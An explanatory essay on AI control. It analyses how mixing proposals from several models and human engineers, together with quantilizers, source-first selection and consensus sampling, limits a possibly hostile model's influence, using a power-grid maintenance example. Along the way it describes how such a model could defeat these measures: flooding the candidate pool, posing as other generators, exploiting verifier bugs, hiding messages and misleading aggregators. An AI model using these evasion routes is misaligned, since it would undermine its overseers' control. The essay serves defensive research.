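# Mixing Proposals from Different AI Models, Trusted Weak Models and Humans to Limit Any One Generator's Influence

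## Choosing among verified proposals, and where the proposals come from

In some plans for using powerful AI safely, the AI proposes solutions to a defined problem but does not make the final decision. A separate procedure checks each proposal against a formal specification, and a fixed rule picks one of those that pass. An organisation can use such a system without trusting the AI, because proposals that fail the check are rejected. But if one AI model wrote all the proposals, it can still steer the outcome in ways the specification does not cover. One remedy is dilution, in which the organisation adds proposals from other sources, such as independently trained models, weaker models it has reason to trust, and people, so that no single source writes them all.

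A *generator* is any source of proposals, whether an AI model, a simple program or a person. Each proposal is a *candidate*, and the *candidate pool* holds the candidates from every generator. The *selection rule* picks one of the candidates that pass verification.

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid needs a maintenance schedule for next year, listing which lines and transformers go out of service in which week, who does the work and where the parts come from. Three generators submit candidates: a strong AI model that nobody has shown to be safe, a much weaker model that the company trusts, and the grid's own engineers. People are working on similar problems. ARIA (2024), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cited the £7 billion cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3 when it argued for AI with safety guarantees in critical infrastructure. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA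 SAGEflex* project works on coordinating large numbers of small devices at the edge of the grid, and one of its aims is to connect its coordination software to ARIA's checking procedure.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the checking side of the design most fully. It defines a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together.

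The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the grid, it would contain the equations of power flow, probabilities for demand and weather, and failure rates for equipment. Without it, one could check only how outputs relate to inputs, not whether they would cause a blackout. The world model will be wrong in places, so the guarantee has to allow for error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With weekly steps and ε at one in a thousand, a plan proved safe for a full year is safe in reality with a probability of at least about 95%.

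The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The grid company might require a less than one in 10,000 chance that any line carries more than its rated load during the year. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of an ARIA research programme, gives a more ambitious specification of the same form. It puts a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

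The *verifier* passes a candidate only if it meets the specification, given the world model. Its strongest output is a formal proof, followed by a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, so the design lets an untrusted AI search for them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof. As long as the checker is sound, nobody has to understand the AI or even the proof.

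*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach, guaranteed safety by design, in its research agenda. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA changed its programme because general-purpose models improved faster than the programme's designers had expected, which made funding specialised models less valuable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the programme's thesis, Ammann moves £18 million from training models to building verification tools and prioritises cybersecurity over physical systems such as grids. Both versions divide the work in the same way between an untrusted searcher and a small trusted checker.

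### What a valid proof can miss

Suppose the strong model submits a schedule that replaces the ageing control units in forty substations with a type that only one company can service, remotely from another continent. The schedule passes because no line ever overloads, as the specification requires, and the specification has no clause about dependence on a supplier. But if that company goes bankrupt, has a security breach or stops responding, the grid operator can no longer maintain its substations.

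This is a *specification gap*, meaning that the specification does not mention some harm, so a harmful candidate can still pass. It differs from a mistake in the world model or a bug in the verifier because every component works as intended. Giving the verifier more computing power would not help. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover effects relevant to the specification, so without a clause about suppliers, there is no reason to include them in the model.

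Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale of eight levels, from having none to having one that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. The overload rule sits around the middle, with other hand-written rules for limited properties. A limited rule may be enough for a narrow task, and engineers routinely write such rules for collision avoidance in robots. Adequate specifications get harder to write as the task becomes more open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss partial remedies: conditions deliberately stricter than safety requires, several specifications applied at once, and AI systems that suggest new clauses or find cases on which two drafts disagree.

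Any of these might lead the grid company to add a clause about suppliers. The clause would close this gap but not the ones nobody has thought of, which a very capable generator may well find before the engineers do. Better verification also makes such gaps more serious because, as Ammann puts it, trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### Why not take the best one?

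The definition of a guaranteed safe system includes no rule for choosing among candidates when many pass verification. The natural approach is to score them, for example by cost, and choose the one with the best score.

Taking the top scorer runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When engineers write schedules in the ordinary way, a cheap one is usually sensible. But when a strong optimiser has tuned thousands of schedules for low cost, the cheapest probably ranks first because of something the score leaves out, such as a discount that the remote supplier offers in return for exclusivity. Dalrymple and colleagues insist for a related reason that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is nothing further to optimise once a candidate has done so. Taking the top scorer restores the pressure to keep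 optimising. It also lets whichever generator can write the top-scoring candidate determine the choice, and in the grid example that is almost certainly the untrusted model.

So designers who worry about specification gaps prefer rules that don't always choose the highest-scoring proposal. The company could draw at random from all the schedules that pass, those above a fixed standard of quality, or the best-scoring fraction. It could also draw a generator at random, using fixed weights, and then draw one of that generator's candidates. These rules differ a good deal in how much influence they leave to a generator that tries to exploit them.

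### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Drawing from the best-scoring fraction has the most developed theory, which goes back to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She called the rule a *quantilizer*. It needs a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives each candidate a probability before scoring. The quantilizer ranks the candidates by score, keeps the best ones until their combined base probability reaches q, and draws from those in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top tenth. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser.

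What makes the rule attractive is a bound on how far it can depart from the base distribution. Write D(a) for the base probability of candidate a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer selects it. Then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. The proof, which follows Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes two lines:

- If a lies above the cut-off, Q(a) = D(a)/q, and if a lies below it, Q(a) = 0.
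- If a lies at the cut-off, it gets the remainder, Q(a) = (q − P)/q, where P is the total base probability above it. Since P + D(a) ≥ q, this is at most D(a)/q.

The same bound holds for any set of harmful candidates, because their probabilities add. If one in 1,000 of the engineers' schedules creates a dangerous dependence on a supplier, a 0.1-quantilizer drawing on those schedules selects such a schedule at most one time in 100. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, which makes it useful when the specification has unknown gaps. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's results, states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and that for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times.

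Carey turns this into a guarantee about performance. He splits the true value of a candidate into the explicit score U and an implicit part I that the designer left out. Suppose the omissions are pure harm, so that I is never above zero, and suppose that a draw from the base distribution loses k on average through them. Then

expected true value ≥ expected score − k/q,

with both expectations taken over the quantilizer's choices. Lowering q buys a better score at the price of a larger possible hidden loss. Taylor also proved a kind of optimality, which *Explained simply quantilizers* treats as the important part of her work: if all you know about the hidden cost is that the base distribution keeps it bounded on average, no other rule offers a better guarantee for the same departure from that distribution.

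Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. Hidden benefits among the low-scoring candidates could then make the base distribution look harmless on average, even though the quantilizer draws only on the high-scoring candidates that do the damage. This is less of a worry for the grid, because a specification gap is harm by definition. Repetition is a greater concern because the factor 1/q in the bound can multiply with every choice, and MIRI's summary warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the company chose a new schedule each month with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence of twelve schedules could become up to a trillion times as likely as under the base distribution.

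### The author of the pool controls the base distribution

This all depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition for relying on a human teacher. Teachers may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Carey tested quantilizers built on recorded human play in simple games, where the recordings provide that protection.

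An untrusted model offers no such protection. In practice, a designer would approximate a quantilizer by sampling some number of candidates and picking at random from the best of them, so the base distribution is whatever process generated the candidates. Suppose the strong model writes all 1,000 schedules, makes 100 of them depend on the remote supplier, and ensures that those 100 are the cheapest. The top tenth then consists entirely of harmful schedules, and a 0.1-quantilizer is certain to select one. The theorem still holds, but D is 0.1 for the harmful set, so the bound on the probability of selecting a harmful schedule is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which provides no protection. Ignoring the score and drawing uniformly from the whole pool would cut the risk to one in ten, but the model could respond by making all 1,000 schedules harmful.

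A rough count of information supports the same conclusion. Choosing one schedule out of 1,000 settles about 10 bits, while a four-kilobyte schedule contains about 32,000. Even a perfectly honest selection rule therefore determines very little of the final schedule, and whoever wrote it determines nearly all the rest, within the specification's limits.

### Many proposers

If whoever generates the pool of proposals has this much control, an obvious response is to use more than one generator. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out an influential version of this idea, the open agency model, in 2023. In much of the earlier writing on AI risk, a single agent forms plans internally and carries them out itself. Drexler wanted to divide this work so that various generative models propose plans, various critics help to compare them, and separate systems carry out the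 chosen plan in small steps under time and budget limits. People set the goals and continue to direct the process. He thought this arrangement suited large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organisations already separate planning from auditing. Most proposals are discarded, which he considered normal for generative models.

Dalrymple built on this model in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of his own plan that he published as davidad. He added in 2024 that he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* traces the plan's name and many of its high-level ideas to Drexler, and Dalrymple and colleagues thank Drexler for the separation between specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

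Drexler's model does not by itself dilute any generator's influence, however. He stresses that it describes roles rather than the systems that fill them, and that large models of any capability could in principle fill any or all of the roles. He also counts the varied outputs that one AI model gives to different prompts and random seeds as diverse. A grid company could therefore follow Drexler's model by asking the strong model for 1,000 different schedules, all of which might still lead to the same supplier. Dilution has a stricter requirement, that candidates come from generators that do not share the same aims or the same blind spots. In the example, the weak model and the engineers supply those candidates.

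Whether their schedules protect the company depends on the answers to three questions.

- How large is the *capability gap*, the difference in typical candidate quality between the generators? If the strong model's schedules are far better than the rest, a rule that favours quality will discard nearly everything the engineers and the weak model wrote.
- How independent are the generators? A second strong model from another developer adds little if both learned from the same data to prefer the same supplier, and engineers who ask an AI for advice may pick up that preference too.
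- What does the company give up? Engineers' time is expensive, and a schedule from a weaker generator may cost more to carry out or leave worn equipment in service for longer.

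## How a mixed pool limits one generator's influence

The extra schedules protect the company only if they reduce the strong model's control over the choice. One measure of that control is *influence share*, the probability that the selected candidate came from a given generator. A generator that writes the whole pool has an influence share of 1. If the company picks one of 1,000 passing schedules uniformly at random and the strong model wrote 200 of them, the model's influence share is 0.2.

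Influence share only measures authorship. A generator can also affect the outcome when somebody else's candidate wins, for instance by changing how the other candidates rank. Suppose the company draws from the cheapest 100 schedules, and the strong model wrote 90 of them. The other ten are the cheapest that anyone else wrote, perhaps the ones that skimp on inspections the specification doesn't require. If one of these wins, it counts towards the engineers' share, even though the strong model's schedules pushed out the engineers' more careful work.

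A generator can also influence candidates it didn't write if their authors read its work. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured this effect in systems where language models answer a question in layers, and each layer reads the previous layer's answers. A final model, the aggregator, writes the answer the user sees, so every other model has an influence share of zero. Yet in the worst case they found, one deceptive model out of seven cut accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions from 92.8% to 44.3%, compared with 37.9% for the aggregator alone.

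That test made the aggregator unusually dependent on the others, because it could not see the passage and each of them saw only part of it. But the deceptive model's misleading text also did damage, beyond the information it left out. When Wolf and colleagues withheld that text from the aggregator, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though this also removed that model's part of the passage. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The grid company can avoid most of the problem by having the engineers and the weak model finish their schedules before they see the strong model's.

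### Drawing from the whole pool

Let wᵢ be the weight of generator i, meaning the fraction of the passing candidates that it wrote. Let hᵢ be the fraction of those candidates that are harmful in some way the specification misses. A uniform draw lands on generator i's work with probability wᵢ, and the candidate is then harmful with probability hᵢ. Adding over the generators gives

probability of harm = Σ wᵢhᵢ.

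Suppose the strong model is hostile and all 200 of its schedules are harmful. The weak model wrote 700, of which 1% are harmful by accident, and the engineers wrote 100, of which 0.1% are harmful on average. The probability that a schedule drawn at random from the pool is harmful is then 0.2 + 0.007 + 0.0001, or about 21%. If the strong model had written all 1,000 schedules, the probability would be 100%.

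Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the strong model, so making the other schedules safer would hardly help. An ordinary mixture of models reduces a hostile generator's contribution only in proportion to its weight. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) note in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that such a mixture stays vulnerable to one unsafe member, and they propose accepting only outputs that several models would be likely to produce.

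### Drawing from the best-scoring fraction

A uniform draw will often pick a mediocre schedule, so the company may prefer to draw from the cheapest fraction q. The pool itself is then the base distribution, and it gives the harmful candidates a total probability of Σ wᵢhᵢ. By the quantilizer bound, selection can multiply that total by at most 1/q:

probability of harm ≤ (Σ wᵢhᵢ)/q.

The same reasoning limits generator i's influence share to wᵢ/q. The generator reaches that limit if its candidates outrank everyone else's, and it can fill the whole selected slice once its weight is at least q.

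With 1,000 schedules and q = 0.1, the slice has 100 places. A strong model that wrote 200 schedules could fill all of them. The formula gives a limit of 0.2/0.1 = 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. If the strong model wrote only 20 schedules, it can take at most 20 of the 100 places, and the risk is at most 20% as long as everyone else's schedules are harmless. If one in 1,000 of the others is harmful, the limit rises to about 21%.

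To keep a generator's influence share below a target t, the company has to keep the generator's weight below tq. For a 1% share with q = 0.1, the strong model could supply only one schedule in 1,000, compared with ten under a uniform draw. This severely restricts a generator that the company presumably included because it writes good schedules.

When a schedule is drawn from all those above a fixed standard, the strong model's share of the draw depends on how much better its schedules are than the others. If all 200 of its schedules clear the standard and only 50 of the other 800 do, its share is 200/250, or 80%. Using a fixed standard is therefore like drawing from a top fraction whose size nobody chose in advance, and it may be no safer than choosing the fraction directly.

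### Pass rates and flooding

These weights refer to candidates that pass verification, so a generator's share of the submissions can be misleading. If generator i submits nᵢ candidates and a fraction pᵢ of them pass, its weight is

wᵢ = nᵢpᵢ / Σ nⱼpⱼ.

Suppose the strong model submits 200 schedules, the weak model 600 and the engineers 200. The verifier passes 95% of the strong model's schedules, 10% of the weak model's and half of the engineers', which leaves 190, 60 and 100 in the pool. The strong model wrote 20% of the submissions but 54% of the pool. Stricter verification can increase that share, because it tends to remove the work of generators that are bad at writing formal proofs.

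A generator can also raise its weight by submitting more. If the other generators have 800 passing schedules between them, the strong model gets half the pool with 800 of its own and 90% with 7,200. An AI model might write that many overnight, which the engineers could never match. Submitting more entries also works on AI agents that choose among listed services. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) found that an attacker with five listings under different names received 60.2% of the agents' selections.

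If scores contain random error, extra entries help even a generator with no bad intentions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

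The gap was within the margin of error, and the practice works because of that noise. The best of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single one, so a developer can gain even by entering identical copies. Similarly, a generator that submits 100 near-copies of a schedule gets 100 chances at a cost estimate that is too low. Singh and colleagues recommend a published limit on private entries, such as three per developer at a time, and a ban on withdrawing bad scores.

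### Drawing the source first

Under *source-first selection*, the company fixes the weights before it sees any candidates. It draws a generator according to those weights and then draws one of that generator's passing candidates. A strong model with a weight of 0.2 has an influence share of 0.2 regardless of how many schedules it submits or whether they are the cheapest.

Drawing lots is an old way to limit a powerful participant's influence. Venice elected its doge through five random drawings and four secret votes, which, as Wolf and colleagues recount, kept any one family from taking control. The modern theory comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, whose *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) considers a rule that draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. No voter can gain by lying, because a ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then its first choice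 wins.

Gibbard proved that if voters rank the options without ties and can never gain by lying, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either one voter has all the influence or only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule never chooses one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators.

He called such lotteries "grossly defective" for community decisions. The grid company has less reason to object, because it wants to limit the strong model's influence rather than satisfy the model's preferences. The theorem is only a parallel, because it covers voters who rank a fixed list, whereas generators write the options themselves. But the company's lottery has a similar drawback, since the strong model is no more likely to be drawn when its schedule is brilliant.

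Voting theorists have also studied near-duplicate candidates. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) opens with Oregon's 1934 election for governor, which a Democrat won after two Republicans split nearly 60% of the vote. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues note that duplicates are even easier to create when the candidates are AI models, since a developer can enter a slightly altered copy. One condition they study, composition consistency, requires a voting rule to give the same result as first choosing among groups of near-duplicates and then choosing within the winning group. Under such a rule, adding copies can't change which group wins.

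Source-first selection has the same two steps but forms the groups differently. Berker and colleagues count a group of candidates as duplicates if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the group between them. The grid company would group schedules by author, which is safer if one generator writes 1,000 schedules that look different but all favor the same supplier.

The company can still use scores if it ranks each generator's candidates separately. Suppose it draws a generator and then picks from the cheapest fraction q of that generator's schedules. The quantilizer bound applies within each list, so

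probability of harm ≤ Σ wᵢ × min(1, hᵢ/q).

A hostile generator now adds at most its weight to the chance of choosing a harmful schedule, however well its schedules score. If the hostile model has a weight of 0.2, q is 0.1, and one in 1,000 of everyone else's schedules is harmful, that chance is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. Ranking the whole pool together gave no guarantee with the same weight and q.

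The following table gives the highest influence share the strong model can reach if its schedules are the cheapest. In the flooding columns, it submits ten times as many passing schedules while the other generators submit no more than before. Under source-first selection, the company has set the strong model's weight at 20% or 2%.

| Selection rule | 200 of 1,000 schedules | After flooding | 20 of 1,000 schedules | After flooding |
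|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 20% | 71% | 2% | 17% |
| Cheapest tenth of the pool | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Source first | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

The strong model's share can exceed its limit if the company draws again whenever the chosen generator has no passing schedule, because redrawing raises the other generators' shares. With weights of 0.2 for the strong model and 0.4 each for the weak model and the engineers, the strong model's share becomes 0.2/0.6, or 33%, whenever the weak model has no passing schedule. To keep the limit at 20%, the company would have to use a fallback instead of redrawing, such as last year's schedule.

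### Harms that need one pick and harms that need several

All these figures are for one decision. Over many decisions, the value of dilution depends on how often a hostile generator has to win.

Sometimes a single selection is enough to do harm. For example, one schedule that installs the remote supplier's control units creates the dependence. If each decision has a 5% chance of selecting such a schedule, the chance of at least one in 50 independent decisions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To keep the risk across all 50 decisions at 5%, the company would need to cut the risk per decision to about 0.1%.

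For harms like this, dilution mostly delays them. If each decision has a 5% chance of a bad pick, the first bad pick comes at the 20th decision on average, whereas a hostile model that writes the whole pool can do the damage at the first. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to discover what the model is doing. Repetition is also a problem for more demanding selection rules. Kalai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to each prompt separately and do not cover harms that arise from multiple interactions.

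Other harms occur only if a model's proposals are picked several times. Suppose the supplier gains real power over the company only if it gets the maintenance contract, the spare-parts contract and the control software, and the company decides on each separately. A strong model with a 20% influence share has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of having its proposals picked all three times, compared with 100% if it wrote every candidate.

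The 0.8% figure assumes that the model has to win those three decisions. If any three wins out of 50 are enough, a 20% share gives it a better than 99% chance, a 5% share about 46%, and a 2% share about 8%. Harm that builds up over many decisions is therefore much harder to prevent through dilution than harm that depends on a few specific contracts.

The company can also choose how often to draw a generator. If it draws one for all 50 decisions, a hostile generator with a 5% share has a 5% chance of ever being selected, compared with 92% if the company draws separately for each decision. But the plan that needs three particular contracts becomes more likely to succeed, because a generator with a 20% share now wins all three 20% of the time. The expected number of hostile picks is the same either way. A company that mainly fears a single irreversible mistake should draw rarely, while one that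 fears a combination of specific decisions should draw for every decision.

### Objections to the argument

The case for dilution depends on four premises, and there is a serious objection to each. The premises are that the other generators' candidates are less often harmful than the suspect's, the company can enforce the weights, the picks are independent, and a candidate does harm only if the company selects it. If all four hold, adding generators reduces the risk by the amounts calculated above.

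**The other generators may produce harmful candidates more often than the strong model.** Let h be the harmful fraction of the strong model's candidates and g the average harmful fraction for the other generators. If one candidate is drawn uniformly at random, reducing the strong model's share of the pool from 1 to w lowers the risk by (1 − w)(h − g), so the risk rises if g is greater than h. Suppose the strong model is honest and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 2,000 schedules, while the others make one in every 100. Reducing its share to 20% raises the risk from 0.05% to 0.81%.

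The company doesn't know whether the model is honest, so dilution resembles insurance. If a hostile model would make every schedule harmful, dilution lowers the expected risk in this example when the company thinks the model has more than about a 1% chance of being hostile. That calculation treats all harms as equally bad. A hostile model would probably look for worse harms than people cause by accident, so dilution could be worthwhile at a lower probability.

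**The weights may be hard to enforce.** Source-first selection requires the company to know who wrote each schedule. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an AI agent by its position in the workflow instead of a verifiable credential, so they accept any process in that position as the agent. In such a system, a hostile model could submit schedules under the engineers' names. It could also manipulate a uniform draw if it could predict the random numbers and put its own schedule in the winning position. The company can require signed submissions and generate the random numbers after the lists close, but both measures have to run on software that the strong model can't alter.

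**The picks may not be independent.** If the weak model has a weight of 0.4 and also favours the same supplier, it and the strong model together have a 60% share. Their chance of winning all three contracts is then 0.6³, or about 22%, instead of 0.8%. One decision can also constrain the next, so a plan that seemed to need three wins may need only the first. Once the company has installed the supplier's control units, even an honest engineer has to write schedules that work with them, and the cheapest compatible parts may come from the same supplier.

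**Rejected candidates can do harm too.** A hostile model could write a proof file that exploits a bug in the verifier as soon as the verifier opens it. An engineer who reads a rejected schedule may like its choice of supplier and copy it the following year. No choice of weights prevents either harm as long as the strong model can submit any candidates. The company could run the verifier on an isolated machine and delete rejected schedules unread, but it would lose any good ideas in them.

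## Accepting only what several generators would propose

Under every rule described so far, a hostile generator keeps some influence over the outcome. Under a stricter rule, the company discards any schedule that no other generator would plausibly have written. If an independent model would have proposed the same schedule with about the same probability, the strong model has had little influence on the result, whatever its aims.

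Exact agreement would be the simplest test. If two models independently write the same schedule, that is a good reason to accept it, even if one of them is malicious. But two long schedules almost never match word for word, so Kalai and colleagues use probabilities instead. A language model gives a probability to every possible output, including those it didn't produce, so the company can calculate how likely one model was to write another's schedule.

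### Consensus sampling step by step

Their algorithm, *consensus sampling*, takes k models and two settings. The first, s, is the number of models the company assumes are safe, without knowing which ones. The second, R, is the maximum number of attempts.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.
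4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, return nothing, which is called *abstention*.

The ratio in the third step is close to 1 when the models agree and close to 0 when only a few of them would have written the output. It can't exceed 1, because the smallest numbers in a list never average more than the whole list.

Suppose there are only three possible schedules, A, B and C, and C creates the dependence on the remote supplier. Two safe models choose between A and B, a hostile model always writes C, and the company sets s = 2.

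| Schedule | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |

A plain mixture of the three models returns C a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returns it, because the two smallest probabilities for C are both zero. The price is that the algorithm sometimes returns nothing. On each attempt it returns A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.20, so it succeeds with probability 0.45. Kalai and colleagues call this number Z. The chance of abstaining is

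(1 − Z)ᴿ,

which is 55% with one attempt and about 9% with four.

With s = 3, the algorithm accepts everything and becomes the plain mixture. With s = 1, it compares each schedule's smallest probability with the average. That smallest probability is zero for every schedule in the table, so the algorithm always abstains. If the company is unsure how many of its models are safe, guessing too low makes the algorithm abstain more often, while guessing too high can let it accept the hostile model's schedules.

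### Why the guarantee holds

The chance of returning a particular schedule on one attempt is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is its average probability under all k models. This average is also the denominator of the acceptance chance, so it cancels, leaving the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R attempts, the chance of returning that schedule is therefore at most R times the average of the s smallest.

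Now take any set of harmful schedules. For each one, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities that any particular group of s models would give it, including the safest group. Adding over the whole set gives

probability of harm ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models),

where a model's risk is its own probability of writing something in the harmful set.

Like the quantilizer bound, this guarantee doesn't require anyone to know what the harmful set contains. But it depends only on the safest s models in the pool. If each safe model in the example had a one in 1,000 chance of writing C by accident, four attempts would return C at most 0.4% of the time. The actual rate would be about 0.2%, compared with 33% for the plain mixture.

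The company can easily add a verifier by treating a schedule that fails verification as a rejected attempt. This makes abstention more likely, but it doesn't raise the chance of returning any harmful schedule.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much hidden information a hostile model can pass through the algorithm. They are concerned about steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text) and deliberate weaknesses in computer code, because no inspection of the output can reliably find either. They prove that the algorithm leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. The proof uses an equivalent procedure in which the safe models alone write R outputs and the hostile models influence only which of these the procedure returns, if any, so there are R + 1 possibilities.

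The limit is 2.3 bits with four attempts and only about 10 bits with 1,000 attempts, out of about 32,000 bits in a whole schedule. This restricts a generator's influence far more tightly than any mixture does.

Both limits apply to a single decision. Over 50 decisions with four attempts each, the limit on leaked information grows to about 116 bits. Rerunning the algorithm after it abstains also weakens the guarantee, since two runs of four attempts are the same as one run of eight.

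### How one member can block an answer

The safety bound holds no matter how little the models agree, but whether the algorithm returns anything depends on their *overlap*, the probability mass that they place on the same outputs. A group's overlap is the smallest probability that any of its models gives each output, summed over all outputs. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. The two safe models in the example have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

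If more than half of the models are safe, a hostile minority can't force the algorithm to abstain every time, provided the safe models overlap. For three models with two safe ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that Z is at least half of the safe pair's overlap. In the example, Z equals this minimum of 0.45, so the hostile model can't lower it further than it does by putting all its probability on C. If the third model had instead been safe and chosen A with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45, Z would have been 0.95, and a single attempt would have failed only 5% of the time instead of 55%.

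A weak but honest model can have the same effect as a hostile one. If it rarely writes anything as good as A or B, its probabilities for them are close to zero, and Z falls towards 0.45 again. If the company is sure of only one of its models, it needs s = 1, which lets any single member block every answer.

An attacker can also benefit from forcing an abstention. If the company then falls back on last year's schedule, and that schedule suits the attacker, the hostile model only has to disagree with the other generators.

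### Overlap shrinks as outputs get longer

Agreement can be harder to reach on real schedules than when there are only three possible schedules. A real schedule is about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce one at a time), and small differences between models can add up over that length.

The best measurements come from work on copyright that inspired consensus sampling. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained pairs of language models by the same method on two separate parts of one dataset. The larger pair, with 350 million parameters per model, disagreed by an average of 0.228 bits per token, or an overlap of about 85% on each token. If the per-token overlaps multiplied, the overlap would be about one in 7 million after 100 tokens and less than one in 10⁶⁸ after 1,000.

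Multiplying overstates the loss, because a model that gives a schedule lower probability at one token may give it higher probability at another. Kalai and colleagues add that a good model adapts to the text so far. If a document begins with one punctuation style, both models will probably continue in it, whichever style each would otherwise use. Vyas and colleagues also found that the pair of 350-million-parameter models lost less than a pair of 125-million-parameter models, which lost 0.508 bits per token. Still, these were small models trained in identical ways, and models from different developers probably have less in common.

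Making more attempts only partly compensates, because the safety bound grows with each one. To return an answer half the time, the company needs about 0.7/Z attempts. If Z is one in a million, that is about 700,000 attempts, and the bound then guarantees nothing unless fewer than one in 700,000 of the safe models' schedules is harmful. In general, the safe models have to be much more likely to agree on a schedule than to write a harmful one.

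Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they see increasing this overlap as the next stage of the research.

### Asking for shorter answers

Agreement is much more common when the answer is short. For a yes-or-no question, overlap is the same as agreement, and Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work fairly well for chemical formulas and factual identifications too.

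*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a simpler version that needs no probabilities. Four models from different families answer each question, and the panel abstains unless all four agree. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the panel was 95.6% accurate when it answered every question. Requiring agreement raised accuracy to 99.5%, and the panel still answered 85% of the questions. On the harder OlympiadBench, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 92.5%, but the panel answered only 53%.

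Agreement helped less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge across many subjects. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, because the models shared errors. In consensus sampling terms, the "safe" models gave substantial probability to wrong answers, and no rule based on agreement can remove those.

The grid company could keep answers short by asking its models which of five suppliers to use, then which week to service each line, and so on. This makes agreement practical, but it turns one decision into many, and the risk adds up. With four attempts per question and a 1 in 1,000 risk of accidental harm from each safe model, the bound allows up to a 0.4% chance of harm per question. Over 50 independent questions, that could reach 18%. Some harms may also appear only when the answers are combined.

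Kalai and colleagues suggest other methods for long outputs. Strong models could give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to plant anything hidden, and the small model would write the final answer. The strong models could also screen that answer. Or developers could train several models to stay close to one standard distribution for each prompt, though training models to resemble each other could give them the same faults. These are all proposals for future work.

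The company could also loosen the rule. Kalai and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. It abstains much less often but leaks up to L more bits, and the risk bound grows by the same factor of 2ᴸ. They argue that this is acceptable because a hostile model that doesn't know the other models' distributions may be unable to exploit the looser rule. That is plausible, but it relies on a guess about what the attacker knows instead of a proof.

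### Who can take part, and what gets thrown away

Consensus sampling needs the probability that each generator would have written a given output. A company that runs the models on its own computers can calculate this, but many commercial services don't reveal probabilities. The engineers can't take part, because nobody can calculate the probability that an engineer would have written a particular 1,000-token schedule.

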